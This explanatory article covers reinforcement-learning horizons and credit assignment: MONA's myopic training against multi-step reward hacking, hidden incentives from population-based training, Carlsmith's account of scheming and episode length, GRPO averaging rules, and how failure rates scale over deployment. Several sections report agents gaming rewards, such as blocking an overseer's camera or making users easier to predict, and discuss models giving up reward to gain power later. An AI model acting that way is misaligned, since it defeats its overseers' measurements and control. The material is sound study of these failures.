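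The safe range of horizons depended on how long the hack took. When the agent needed more boxes, and therefore more steps, to block the camera, it could look further ahead without learning to do so. A designer would not normally know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so would have to choose a cautiously short horizon.

The researchers also started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA removed the behaviour, so its success in the grid did not depend on the agent failing to discover the hack.

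### Approval that depends on results

An overseer who is unsure whether an action is useful would undo much of the protection by waiting to see what it leads to. In one test, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model, which did not learn during training, finish each task, and used the result as approval for the agent's first step. The agent learned to take first steps that steered the frozen model towards the undesired outcome, and multi-step hacking returned even though training was still myopic.

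The paper describes a range of ways to construct approval. At the safest end, the overseer predicts how useful the action would be if the overseer had to finish the task. A less restrictive option is for the overseer to predict how useful the action would be if the agent carried on, without seeing what the agent does next. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the real outcome and bases approval on it, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

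Better predictions are not always safer. Suppose an overseer uses a prediction market to set the approval, with traders betting on the final reward. Traders who spot a hack will predict a high reward without having to explain why, and the overseer will approve the hack without understanding it.

MONA conflicts with one remedy for short feedback windows. The shopping chatbot trained by Liang and colleagues became more truthful when its raters learned how the purchase had turned out, and MONA excludes that kind of information by design. The chatbot's false claims were single-step hacks, which MONA does not prevent. Farquhar and colleagues would keep approval based on foresight and use other methods against such hacks. Which approach is better in a given case probably depends on whether an agent can more easily fool someone about an action or arrange an outcome that only looks good.

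### What the short horizon costs

An agent trained with MONA will generally earn less measured reward than one trained to maximize the whole return. Part of this loss is intended, since some of the lost reward would have come from hacks. But the agent also misses good strategies that the overseer does not understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first thought was a mistake and later considered brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it.

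The usual trade-off between safety and performance also does not always hold, because looking further ahead can reduce the total reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets the best possible total, 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91 because it chooses a path that looks better over two steps but ends badly. Only optimizing over the full length of the task guarantees the highest reward.

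Designers also have to decide what counts as a step. In the programming task, the model could write code in the second step that just listed the expected answers to its tests. MONA doesn't prevent this, because the hack fits inside one step. Steps therefore have to be small enough that the overseer can judge each one accurately and no single step can do unacceptable damage. As with binning, changing the length of a step changes what the system can learn, even if the rest of the design stays the same.

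In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues saw MONA as preparation for systems whose strategies people can no longer check. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, because people could probably still detect and correct most reward hacking.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) later revisited the camera grid. Heath first examined the original team's released results, in which ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and MONA led to it in none. This check confirms what the released data contain but does not repeat the experiment.

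Heath then replaced the perfect approval with approval from simple classifiers trained to recognise intended behaviour and hacking. The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It trained for 1,536 steps, whereas the original runs lasted about a million, and most of Heath's settings had only one run. An agent that has hardly learned to push a box is unlikely to block a camera, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

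### When a discount factor of zero looks ahead

MONA relies on the training process ignoring later rewards. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that setting the discount factor to zero does not guarantee this.

Some systems can change their own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, can get better at predicting clicks by learning what its users like, or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. Designers usually want only the first. The incentive to change users exists whenever doing so would improve later performance, but it stays hidden if the learning method never connects an action with its later benefit. Changing the method can then reveal the incentive, even though the rewards stay the same.

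The change they examined was population-based training, which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. Several learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, the program replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly varies every learner's settings. This adds an outer loop of selection around each learner's ordinary training.

Krueger and colleagues built two small tests in which a short-sighted learner should ignore a long-term benefit. In the prediction test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes exactly zero on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds just over 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the error on the next step. This lowers total error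 in the long run if that variance is above 0.25, but a learner that considers only the current step should never do it.

In the other test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. The rewards are

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected on the previous step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the previous step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current step's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's by 1, so cooperation is worthwhile if γ is above 0.5. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. With γ at zero the agent should defect, and Krueger and colleagues count cooperation as a failure. The equivalent failure in a recommender would be to accept a few poor predictions today in order to make users more predictable tomorrow.

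Learners trained without the outer loop of population-based training passed both tests almost every time. With it, they often failed, especially when the population was large and selection was frequent. Each learner still had a discount factor of zero, but the program copied the ones that had happened to cooperate because they were collecting the benefits when it compared scores.

Failures occurred even when selection took place after every step, so the interval between rounds of selection did not fully explain the effect. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so cooperation is correlated with high rewards. To separate this correlation from the longer time span, the researchers used a different outer loop that maximized the sum of recent rewards. That loop caused failures only when the sum covered more than one step.

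The correlation can cause failures even without an outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. In the prisoner's dilemma test, with a discount factor of zero and random exploration on a tenth of the steps, it failed in three of five runs and cooperated 80–90% of the time. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But an agent that keeps defecting mostly sees defection follow defection, which earns −0.5, and one that keeps cooperating mostly sees cooperation follow cooperation, which earns 0. The two estimates can then stay close enough for cooperation to continue.

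### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. The program runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next reward of whichever learner takes its place, so cooperating gives it no advantage when the program compares the learners.

Swapping reduced the failures in both small tests to roughly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also worked for Q-learning.

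It did not work well in a larger simulation of a news recommender, where showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and people who disliked what they saw used the service less. The recommender was trained only to predict clicks. Over 20 trials, population-based training with 20 learners made its predictions accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained.

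The researchers built some of this change into the simulation, so it would have happened anyway. When they compared recommenders at the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only above about 60% accuracy, and less below that. A test on a weak learner could therefore have missed the problem. A remedy that had passed both small tests failed in the more complicated setting.

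The same problem could affect MONA. Suppose a team trains an agent myopically but chooses the learning rate, or the version to release, by total reward over complete tasks. This adds an outer loop that favours agents with successful multi-step strategies, including hacks, even if the discount factor stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues state that they did not tune their language-model settings to any specific measure, so this is less of a concern for their results.

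### The span that training covers

These results fit the distinction in *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) between the incentivized episode and the intuitive episode. The incentivized episode is the stretch of time that training directly pressures the model to optimize. The intuitive episode is the unit people would naturally pick out, such as one game or one conversation. Carlsmith needs a precise meaning for "episode" because the report examines whether an AI system might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which depends partly on how far into the future the system's goals reach.

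The intuitive episode can differ from the period over which training puts pressure on a model. A company might train an assistant on separate conversations and treat each as an episode, even though the same people come back every day and what the assistant told them on Monday affects how they rate it on Tuesday. If the company updates the model using only the rating of each conversation, it may put little pressure on the model to plan for Tuesday. If it also runs several versions for a week and keeps the one with the best average rating, it favours versions that make people easier to please over the week. The pressure then covers seven days, although the intuitive episode is still one conversation.

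The length of the incentivized episode matters when developers interpret a model's behaviour. Carlsmith argues that people too quickly assume that a model that wants the reward training encourages must want as much reward as possible over all time. A model that cares only about reward within the incentivized episode has no reason of its own to sacrifice that reward for power afterwards. But if the episode is longer than developers believe, a model could give up reward in one conversation to gain more in a later one simply because training favoured this. Tests confined to single conversations would probably miss this behaviour.

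One objection is that the length of the incentivized episode does not determine what the model wants. Carlsmith agrees that reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely without settling which goals produce them. If coins are the only gold objects in training, a model rewarded for collecting coins may learn to want gold objects in general. Similarly, a model rewarded for profit within a quarter might learn to want profit with no time limit, if it never had to choose between this quarter and the next. The incentivized episode is therefore not an upper limit on how far ahead a model's goals can reach. Carlsmith separately discusses why goals might extend beyond it and whether longer episodes or deliberate training on long tasks would affect the risk.

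The boundary may also be hard to locate. Companies withdraw unpopular models, copy features of successful ones and train new models on old conversations. These practices select for effects that take months to appear, so on a broad reading the incentivized episode might have no clear end. Carlsmith's definition is narrower because it refers to direct pressure, and choosing one of a few finished models usually exerts much less pressure than thousands of training updates. But the two differ only in degree. In the recommender simulation, repeated selection among 20 learners was enough to change the result.

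Developers can measure this pressure in simple cases by letting a model give up some reward now for a larger one after a known delay, and checking whether training makes it do so more or less often. The prisoner's dilemma test does this for a delay of one step. Longer delays would require longer experiments, and a model that had not yet found the higher-reward strategy could look as short-sighted as one with no incentive to find it.

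## Averaging over tokens and turns when language models are trained

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the time step is usually a token (a word or part of a word). In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length. The discount factor is commonly 1, and the only reward usually comes at the end. A 1,000-token answer is therefore an episode of 1,000 steps with a single reward.

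Every token in that answer has the same return, so the return cannot separate good tokens from bad ones. Older methods train a second network to estimate how well the answer is going at each point. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without one. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer i is

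Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and every token in the answer gets this same advantage. If one of two answers is right (reward 1) and the other is wrong (reward 0), the advantages are +1 and −1. Training makes every token of the right answer more likely and every token of the wrong one less likely, including any sound reasoning in the wrong answer. How strongly it does so depends on how the program averages over tokens.

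### Three averaging rules

Let n be the number of answers in the group, Tᵢ the length of answer i, and uᵢₜ the change to the model that would make token t of answer i more likely. Apart from a limit on how far one update can go, three common rules are

- per answer, then across answers (GRPO): (1/n) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ Aᵢuᵢₜ
- over all tokens in the group (DAPO, a 2025 variant): (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ Aᵢuᵢₜ, where N is the group's total number of tokens
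- division by a fixed constant (Dr. GRPO, also from 2025): (1/C) Σᵢ Σₜ Aᵢuᵢₜ, where C might be the number of answers times the maximum length.

Suppose the right answer has 100 tokens, the wrong one has 1,000, and the maximum is 2,000, so that C is 4,000.

| Rule | Weight of each right token | Weight of each wrong token | Right answer in total | Wrong answer in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
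| Per answer | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All tokens | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Fixed constant | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

Per-answer averaging gives the two answers equal weight, but each token in the wrong answer counts a tenth as much as each token in the right one. The other two rules weight all tokens equally, so the wrong answer gets ten times the weight of the right one.

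Those two rules differ only when there is more than one group. Suppose both answers to a second question have 100 tokens. All-token averaging gives each of these tokens a weight of 1/200, which is 5.5 times the weight of a token in the first group. With a fixed constant, tokens in both groups have the same weight.

### Which rule goes easy on long wrong answers

In the GRPO formula, 1/Tᵢ multiplies Aᵢ, so per-answer averaging effectively divides each answer's advantage by its length. A right answer then counts as +0.01 if it has 100 tokens and +0.001 if it has 1,000. A wrong answer counts as −0.01 or −0.001 at the same lengths. Training therefore favors short right answers over long ones, but it also favors long wrong answers over short ones. Few designers would want to favor long wrong answers, and the reward has no term for length.

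The other rules don't divide an answer's advantage by its own length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient of the expected reward sums the terms for all steps without dividing by their number. Dividing this sum by a fixed constant changes only the size of the update. All-token averaging is close to this, but its divisor varies from group to group.

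Practical guides disagree about which rule causes which bias. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, writes that under all-token averaging "a long wrong answer spreads its penalty thin", and recommends per-answer averaging as the cure. The formulas show the reverse. Under all-token averaging, each token in a wrong answer gets the same penalty however long the answer is, while under per-answer averaging the penalty per token shrinks as the answer gets longer. Verma is right that long answers carry more total weight under all-token averaging. But a developer who followed this advice to stop wrong answers getting longer would switch to the rule that penalizes long wrong answers least.

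Sometimes the longer answer is the better one. In *Falcon Perception-HD*, Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list every object in crowded images. A complete list could exceed 30,000 tokens, while a much less complete one was about a tenth as long. With per-answer averaging, each token of the complete list would have received about a tenth as much reinforcement as a token of the shorter list at the same advantage, which would have discouraged the model from listing more objects. They therefore divided by a fixed constant instead of the answer's length.

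### When splitting a batch changes the weights

A batch of training text often doesn't fit in a computer's memory, so developers use gradient accumulation, processing the batch in smaller pieces and adding up the updates before changing the model. The result should be the same as processing the whole batch at once. In October 2024, developers at Unsloth and Hugging Face, which both make widely used training software, publicized and began to fix an error that had made the results differ.

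The software averaged the loss over the tokens in each piece, then averaged the pieces equally. If piece m has a total loss of Sₘ over Nₘ tokens and there are M pieces, the two calculations are

- intended: (S₁ + … + S_M) / (N₁ + … + N_M)
- actual: (S₁/N₁ + … + S_M/N_M) / M

Averaging within each piece of a batch and then across pieces gives the same result as averaging over all the tokens at once if the pieces have the same number of tokens. Otherwise, tokens in shorter pieces count for more. If a batch has one text of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, each token should have a weight of 1/1,100. When memory limits put each text in a separate piece, the aggregation rule changes to per-answer averaging, and the weights become 0.005 for each token in the shorter text and 0.0005 for each token in the longer one.

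The error affected ordinary training on example texts, which involves no reward, but the same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning. A developer who chooses all-token averaging and then splits the batch into single answers gets GRPO's weights unless the program first counts the tokens in the whole batch. The same can happen when several processors each average their own share of a batch. Dividing by a fixed constant avoids the problem as long as every piece uses the same constant.

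### Averaging right and wrong answers separately

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, object to both the per-answer and the all-token rule. Their argument against the all-token rule starts from the size of the advantages. If k of n answers are right, GRPO gives

- each right answer √((n − k)/k)
- each wrong answer −√(k/(n − k)).

With 4 right answers out of 16, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Apart from rounding, four times 1.73 equals twelve times 0.58, so the right and wrong answers balance. All-token averaging then multiplies each group's total by the average length of its answers. If the wrong answers are three times as long on average, they have three times as much influence on the update as the right ones.

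Balanced Aggregation averages over all tokens of the right answers and over all tokens of the wrong ones, then weights the two averages by the number of answers on each side. For a group of four answers, the weights are

| Answer | Per answer | All tokens | Balanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, 100 tokens | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| Right, 300 tokens | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.375 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
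| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.417 |

The right and wrong sides each have a total weight of 0.5, divided equally among their tokens. The wrong side has three times as many tokens, so a wrong token counts only a third as much as a right one. If all the wrong answers in a group got longer, the penalty per token would fall, just as it does for a single answer under GRPO.

Huang and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, on two sets of maths problems, with 16 answers per problem and 500 training steps. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six maths and coding tests, at its peak during training and at the last step.

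| Training data and model | Per answer | All tokens | Balanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.8, then 34.5 | 36.0, then 33.6 | 36.3, then 34.2 |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5, then 44.8 | 48.8, then 43.6 | 49.3, then 47.0 |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.1, then 31.7 | 35.4, then 32.9 | 34.2, then 33.2 |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 48.1, then 46.1 | 48.4, then 43.5 | 48.8, then 46.4 |

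At the last step, the balanced rule beats the next best rule in three of the four settings, by 2.1, 0.3 and 0.3 points. The table gives no margins of error, so only the 2.1-point lead looks like more than noise, and it comes from a single setting. At the peak, the balanced rule leads in two settings.

Huang and colleagues conclude that all-token averaging suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B and per-answer averaging suits Qwen3-1.7B. They attribute this to answer length, which varied more in the first model and differed more between right and wrong answers in the second. Only two of the four settings fit this pattern at both the peak and the last step. In the other two, all-token averaging has the higher peak and per-answer averaging the higher final score. So even the comparison between the two rules depends on whether one uses the highest or the last score from training.

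They also report that under all-token averaging, the loss of Qwen2.5-Math-7B drifted well above zero, while the other two rules kept it close to zero. This is weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because a positive loss mainly shows that wrong answers were longer than right ones. For the right answer of 100 tokens and the wrong answer of 1,000, and a model that has hardly changed since it wrote them, the loss is −(100 − 1,000)/1,100, or 0.82, under all-token averaging and zero under per-answer averaging. The large falls in accuracy from peak to last step, such as 4.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B on Polaris, are better evidence that all-token averaging can be unstable.

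### How long answers should be

A bias towards short answers is not always harmful, because longer answers are not always better. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three models with different penalties on length. In many settings, accuracy rose with average length up to an intermediate point, then levelled off or fell. The best version of Qwen3-4B-Base with a length penalty solved 24.7% of the problems in AIME 2024, a maths competition, using about 6,600 tokens per answer. Without a penalty, the model solved 19.5% using over 12,000 tokens. For Qwen3-1.7B, however, training without a penalty did as well as the best penalty or slightly better.

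The best answer length also depends on how someone uses the answers. As answers got longer, individual answers varied more, but the most common answer to each problem kept getting more accurate, even where the accuracy of individual answers had stopped rising. In an invented example, one model always solves 50 of 100 problems and never solves the rest, while another solves 80 of the 100 six times out of ten and never solves the other 20. A user who takes one answer per problem gets 50% right with the first model and 48% with the second. A user who takes the most common of many answers gets about 50% with the first and 80% with the second.

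Length penalties therefore change what the model is for, as well as what it costs to run. In one method that Nohara and colleagues tested, called ALP, the reward is

1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, minus β × length × max(a, 1/n)

where a is the share of the model's answers to that problem that are right, n is the number of answers in the group and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.00002, a 5,000-token answer loses 0.08 on a problem that the model solves 80% of the time, but only 0.01 on one it solves 10% of the time. The model can thus spend more tokens on hard problems at little cost. Another method, RLOO-LP, reduces the reward only for right answers, so it does nothing to shorten wrong ones directly.

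Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO can greatly magnify the effect of a small penalty. Suppose both answers to an easy problem are right, and a length penalty lowers their rewards to 0.95 and 0.85. The mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if one answer were right and the other wrong. Without the penalty, both advantages would be zero, so on problems that the model always solves, only length affects the advantages.

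### Answers that reach the limit

Every training run sets a maximum answer length, and the program needs a rule for answers that reach it. A cut-off answer usually lacks a final result, so a program that only checks for the right result gives it a reward of zero. This treats reaching an external limit as failing the task. In robot training, the program can bootstrap at the limit from an estimate of future reward, but GRPO has no such estimate.

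Suppose a model can solve a problem with a quick method or a careful one. The quick method always fits within the limit and is right 30% of the time. The careful method would be right 50% of the time if it could always finish, but the limit cuts off half of its attempts. If the cut-off attempts would have been right as often as the others, the careful method earns an average reward of 0.25 and the quick one 0.30, so training favours the quick one. With a limit long enough for every attempt, training would favour the careful one.

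The designer could instead leave cut-off answers out of the update. The careful method then scores 0.50. However, the model has no incentive to finish, and training never discourages an answer that repeats itself until the limit. As a compromise, DAPO gradually lowers the reward as an answer approaches the limit. Nohara and colleagues turned this off to study length penalties separately, and chose a limit of about 16,000 tokens so that fewer than 10% of answers exceeded it at the start of training.

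Choosing a limit on this basis is sensible, but the share can change as training lengthens the answers. Cut-off answers also widen the length gap between right and wrong answers that Huang and colleagues identified as a weakness of all-token averaging, because they are as long as the limit allows and nearly always score zero.

### One reward for a whole run

An agent that searches the web or edits software works in turns. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and a tool call, and the tool returns a result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, describes runs of 10 to over 100 turns. In one set-up for fixing software, runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Credit assignment means deciding how much each earlier action contributed to a later reward. Plain GRPO gives every turn in a run the same credit.

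In a hypothetical run, an agent makes 19 useful tool calls, each with 500 tokens of reasoning, then deletes the wrong file in a final turn of 50 tokens. The task fails, and every token gets the same negative advantage. The deletion accounts for 50 of the 9,550 tokens, so it receives about 0.5% of the penalty, and the rest discourages useful work. If an equally careless deletion happens to do no damage in another run and the task succeeds, training reinforces the deletion along with everything else.

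With enough runs, these errors tend to cancel out, because useful calls appear more often in successful runs. Crediting whole runs is therefore noisy but not systematically wrong. The noise can still be severe. The survey cites RAGEN, a system whose agents settled into repetitive, safe behaviour when their only feedback came at the end of a run.

Giving credit per turn requires an estimate of how well the run is going after each turn. Suppose the chance of success starts at 20%, rises to 90% over the 19 useful calls and drops to zero after the deletion. If credit equals the change in that chance, each useful call gets about +0.04 and the deletion gets −0.90. The credits sum to −0.20, the difference between the final and initial chances. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate estimates cancel, so an agent can't raise the total by adding pointless turns.

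The rule for combining step scores also affects which run scores higher. Suppose a judge gives the 19 useful calls 0.9 each and the deletion 0.1. Their sum is 17.2, while a flawless run of five calls at 0.9 sums to only 4.5. The mean favours the flawless run, but only by 0.90 to 0.86. Zhang describes a method called PURE that values each point in a run by the lowest score still to come, so an agent can't offset an error with many safe steps. On its own, though, the minimum gives all 19 useful calls a value of 0.1, because the deletion comes after them all.

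### Credit for each tool call

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) estimates progress from how predictable the correct answer has become. After each tool call, it computes the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to the correct answer, given the transcript so far. The gap d is the average negative log-probability per token of that answer, plus a small constant, so a smaller gap means a more predictable answer. A call that changes the gap from d to d′ receives a credit of log(d/d′), so halving the gap earns 0.69 however large the gap was.

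A search may only produce a list of links, and the evidence appears when the agent opens one of them. TRACE therefore gives each call a weighted average of its own credit and the credits of the next few calls. In the reported runs, this look-ahead window covered three calls, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. For an invented run with an initial gap of 4, the credits are

| Tool call | Gap afterwards | Credit for this call alone | Credit with the three-call window |
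| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.69 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 3 | −1.10 | −1.10 |

The third call halved the gap but gets negative credit because a bad call followed it. The window therefore brings back some of the misplaced blame that credit per turn was meant to remove, though only over a short distance. (The full method also adds a share of the final outcome to calls whose window reaches the end of the run.)

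Tao and colleagues trained two models to answer questions that required long chains of searches. Averaged over four benchmarks, the smaller model scored 34.0 with TRACE and 29.5 with GRPO, and the larger one scored 38.1 and 32.5. On one benchmark, they also varied the length of the window. The smaller model scored 30.0 without any per-turn credit, 34.7 and 35.6 with moderate windows, and 28.9 with the longest. These comparisons use single training runs, so differences of a point or so mean little, but the longest window seems to have cancelled the whole benefit of per-turn credit.

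In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the agent helps to assign its own credit. When its transcript gets too long, it writes a summary and cites the turns that mattered. Training gives cited turns extra credit if the run succeeds, then compares similar turns across runs on the same question. A turn cited in at least two successful runs and no failed runs gets a larger boost. A turn cited in both successful and failed runs gets none, and one cited at least twice, but only in failed runs, can get an extra penalty.

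The table gives accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions.

| Method | 32-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 33.3% | 27.7% |
| Summaries without credit per turn | 36.9% | 32.1% |
| Self-Credit | 47.0% | 40.6% |
| Self-Credit without comparing runs | 41.0% | 28.9% |
| Self-Credit without penalties for repeated failures | 34.9% | 26.5% |

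About a quarter to a third of the gain over GRPO appears with summaries alone, so not all of it comes from better credit assignment. The test had only 83 questions, so each was worth 1.2 points. The full method's gains are too large to depend on one or two questions, but the smaller differences in the table could easily be chance.

### Whether finer credit brings new errors

A program that gives credit for progress needs a way to measure it, and training can exploit that measure or inherit its mistakes. Without penalties for repeated failures, the smaller model in the Self-Credit study searched too much and did not learn to commit to an answer. Yin and colleagues think it was probably over-optimizing for the extra credit. Their matching rule could also punish a sensible first search only because the runs that cited it went wrong later.

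TRACE depends on the assumption that a predictable answer means real progress. A page that happens to mention the correct answer could earn credit even if it gives the agent no reason to believe that answer. The method also needs a short, known answer. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit an agent writing a large software change, because many different results could be correct.

Another method, GiGPO, compares turns that start from the same situation in different runs. In the Self-Credit study, the larger model scored 38.2% on BrowseComp-Plus with GiGPO and 33.3% with GRPO. But on GAIA, a test of research tasks, a different model scored 13.3% with GiGPO and 34.3% with GRPO. In the TRACE study, the same approach did worse than GRPO on average at both model sizes. So giving credit per turn is not always better than giving it for the whole run.

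The averaging rule makes these comparisons harder to interpret. The objective in the Self-Credit paper averages over all tokens in the group. The objective in the TRACE paper averages within each run, but the paper's list of settings for the larger model includes "Per-token loss", which would normally mean averaging over all tokens. Two baselines called GRPO may therefore weight long runs differently.

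Zhang proves that it can be impossible to determine from transcripts even whether an action helped or hurt, whatever method is used. Suppose a server is in one of two hidden states, an agent happens to use tool A whenever the server is in state 1 and tool B whenever it is in state 2, and every run succeeds. The transcripts would be the same whether A works in both states and B only in state 2, which makes A the better tool, or B works in both and A only in state 1, which makes B better.

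To find out, a developer has to restore the server to the same state and try both tools. This is often possible in a simulated environment, but not on the live web, where pages change between visits. Developers could restore the state for a small sample of turns and check whether the credit estimates they make without restoring it at least have the right sign.

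## How evaluation scores depend on the period they cover

Training requires a choice about how to average over tokens and turns, and evaluators make a similar choice when they report how often a system fails. They can count failures per action, per conversation, per user per week, or over the whole time the system is in use. A longer period gives the system more chances to fail, so the same behaviour produces a higher failure rate.

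### From one action to a whole deployment

Suppose an agent fails on a fraction p of its actions and the failures are independent. It completes one action without failing with probability 1 − p, and n actions with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1% and invented amounts of use, this gives

| Period | Actions | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures |
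| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One action | 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| One conversation | 20 | 2.0% | 0.02 |
| One user's week | 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| One user's ten weeks | 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| Ten weeks with 1,000 users | 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 1,000 |

The expected number of failures is the more useful figure when a failure wastes a minute of someone's time, but the chance of any failure matters more when a single one could delete a company's records. To keep that chance below 1% over 1,000 actions, the agent's failure rate could be no more than about 0.001% per action. A short test cannot establish a rate that low. An agent that fails on 0.1% of its actions still has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 test actions without a failure, and a tester would need about 300,000 consecutive actions without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was as low as 0.001%.

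### When failures cluster

Failures often have a common cause. Suppose 1% of users work with an unusual file format that makes the agent fail on 10% of its actions, and it never fails for anyone else. The average failure rate is 0.1%, so the expected number of failures per user over 1,000 actions is one, the same as if failures were independent at that rate. But only 1% of users see a failure, instead of 63%, and each of them sees about 100.

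The formula is concave in p, so by Jensen's inequality, if failure rates differ between users, using the average rate overstates the share of users who see a failure. The same inequality determined the direction of the errors in averaged incomes. The formula can also understate that share when failures are regularly spaced. If a fault occurs on exactly every thousandth action, everyone who takes 1,000 actions will see it. Evaluators therefore need to record which user each failure affected, as well as the number of failures.

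OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives real rates for two units. The rates describe signs of distress among users, not failures by ChatGPT.

| Possible sign of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

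*OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is over a million people a week. The rate per message, one in 2,000, sounds much rarer.

If the average user sent 20 messages a week (an invented figure) and each message had an independent 0.05% chance of containing a sign of suicidal thoughts, about 1% of users would send one in a given week. The reported share of users is far lower, at 0.15%, which suggests that a small group sends several such messages each. The comparison is inexact because the figure for users counts only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

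A weekly rate also does not determine a yearly one. If the weekly rate is 0.15%, the yearly rate could range from 0.15%, if the same people are counted every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people every week. Anyone planning support services would need to know which figure is closer to the truth.

OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, so later figures might not be comparable with earlier ones. A later OpenAI update addresses risks that become clear only over time, from signs spread across several messages. A system that checked each message separately could miss them.

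### One success in several attempts, or all of them

Evaluators often let a model attempt each task several times. They can count the task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, or only if all k do. If the model succeeds on a task with probability p per attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chances are

- at least one of k: 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- all k: pᵏ

Counting a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds makes sense when a reliable checker, such as a program that checks proofs, can pick out the correct attempt. Requiring all k attempts to succeed is better for an agent that handles the same kind of refund request every day, because each customer gets only one attempt.

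The two scores can rank models in opposite orders. In this invented example, one model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while the other has a 50% chance of solving each task.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always solves the same half | 50% | 50% | **50%** |
| Even chance on every task | 50% | **97%** | 3% |

The single-attempt score is the same for both, so it cannot be used to predict either of the others. Putting the average of 50% into the formulas would give 97% and 3% for both models, which is wrong for the first. Evaluators have to calculate the chances task by task and then average them. If c of n recorded attempts at a task succeed, an unbiased estimate of the chance that at least one of k succeeds is

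1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For all k succeeding, it is C(c, k) / C(n, k).

The same ambiguity affects a widely quoted measure of AI progress, the time horizon calculated by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a curve of each model's success rate against the time human experts need for a task. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and METR calculates an 80% horizon in the same way. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. A model with a 27-hour horizon completes about half the tasks of that length, but the horizon doesn't show whether it would complete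 the same half on every attempt. Given five attempts at each task, the model could solve about 97% of them at least once if its attempts succeed independently, or still only 50% if it always succeeds on the same tasks.

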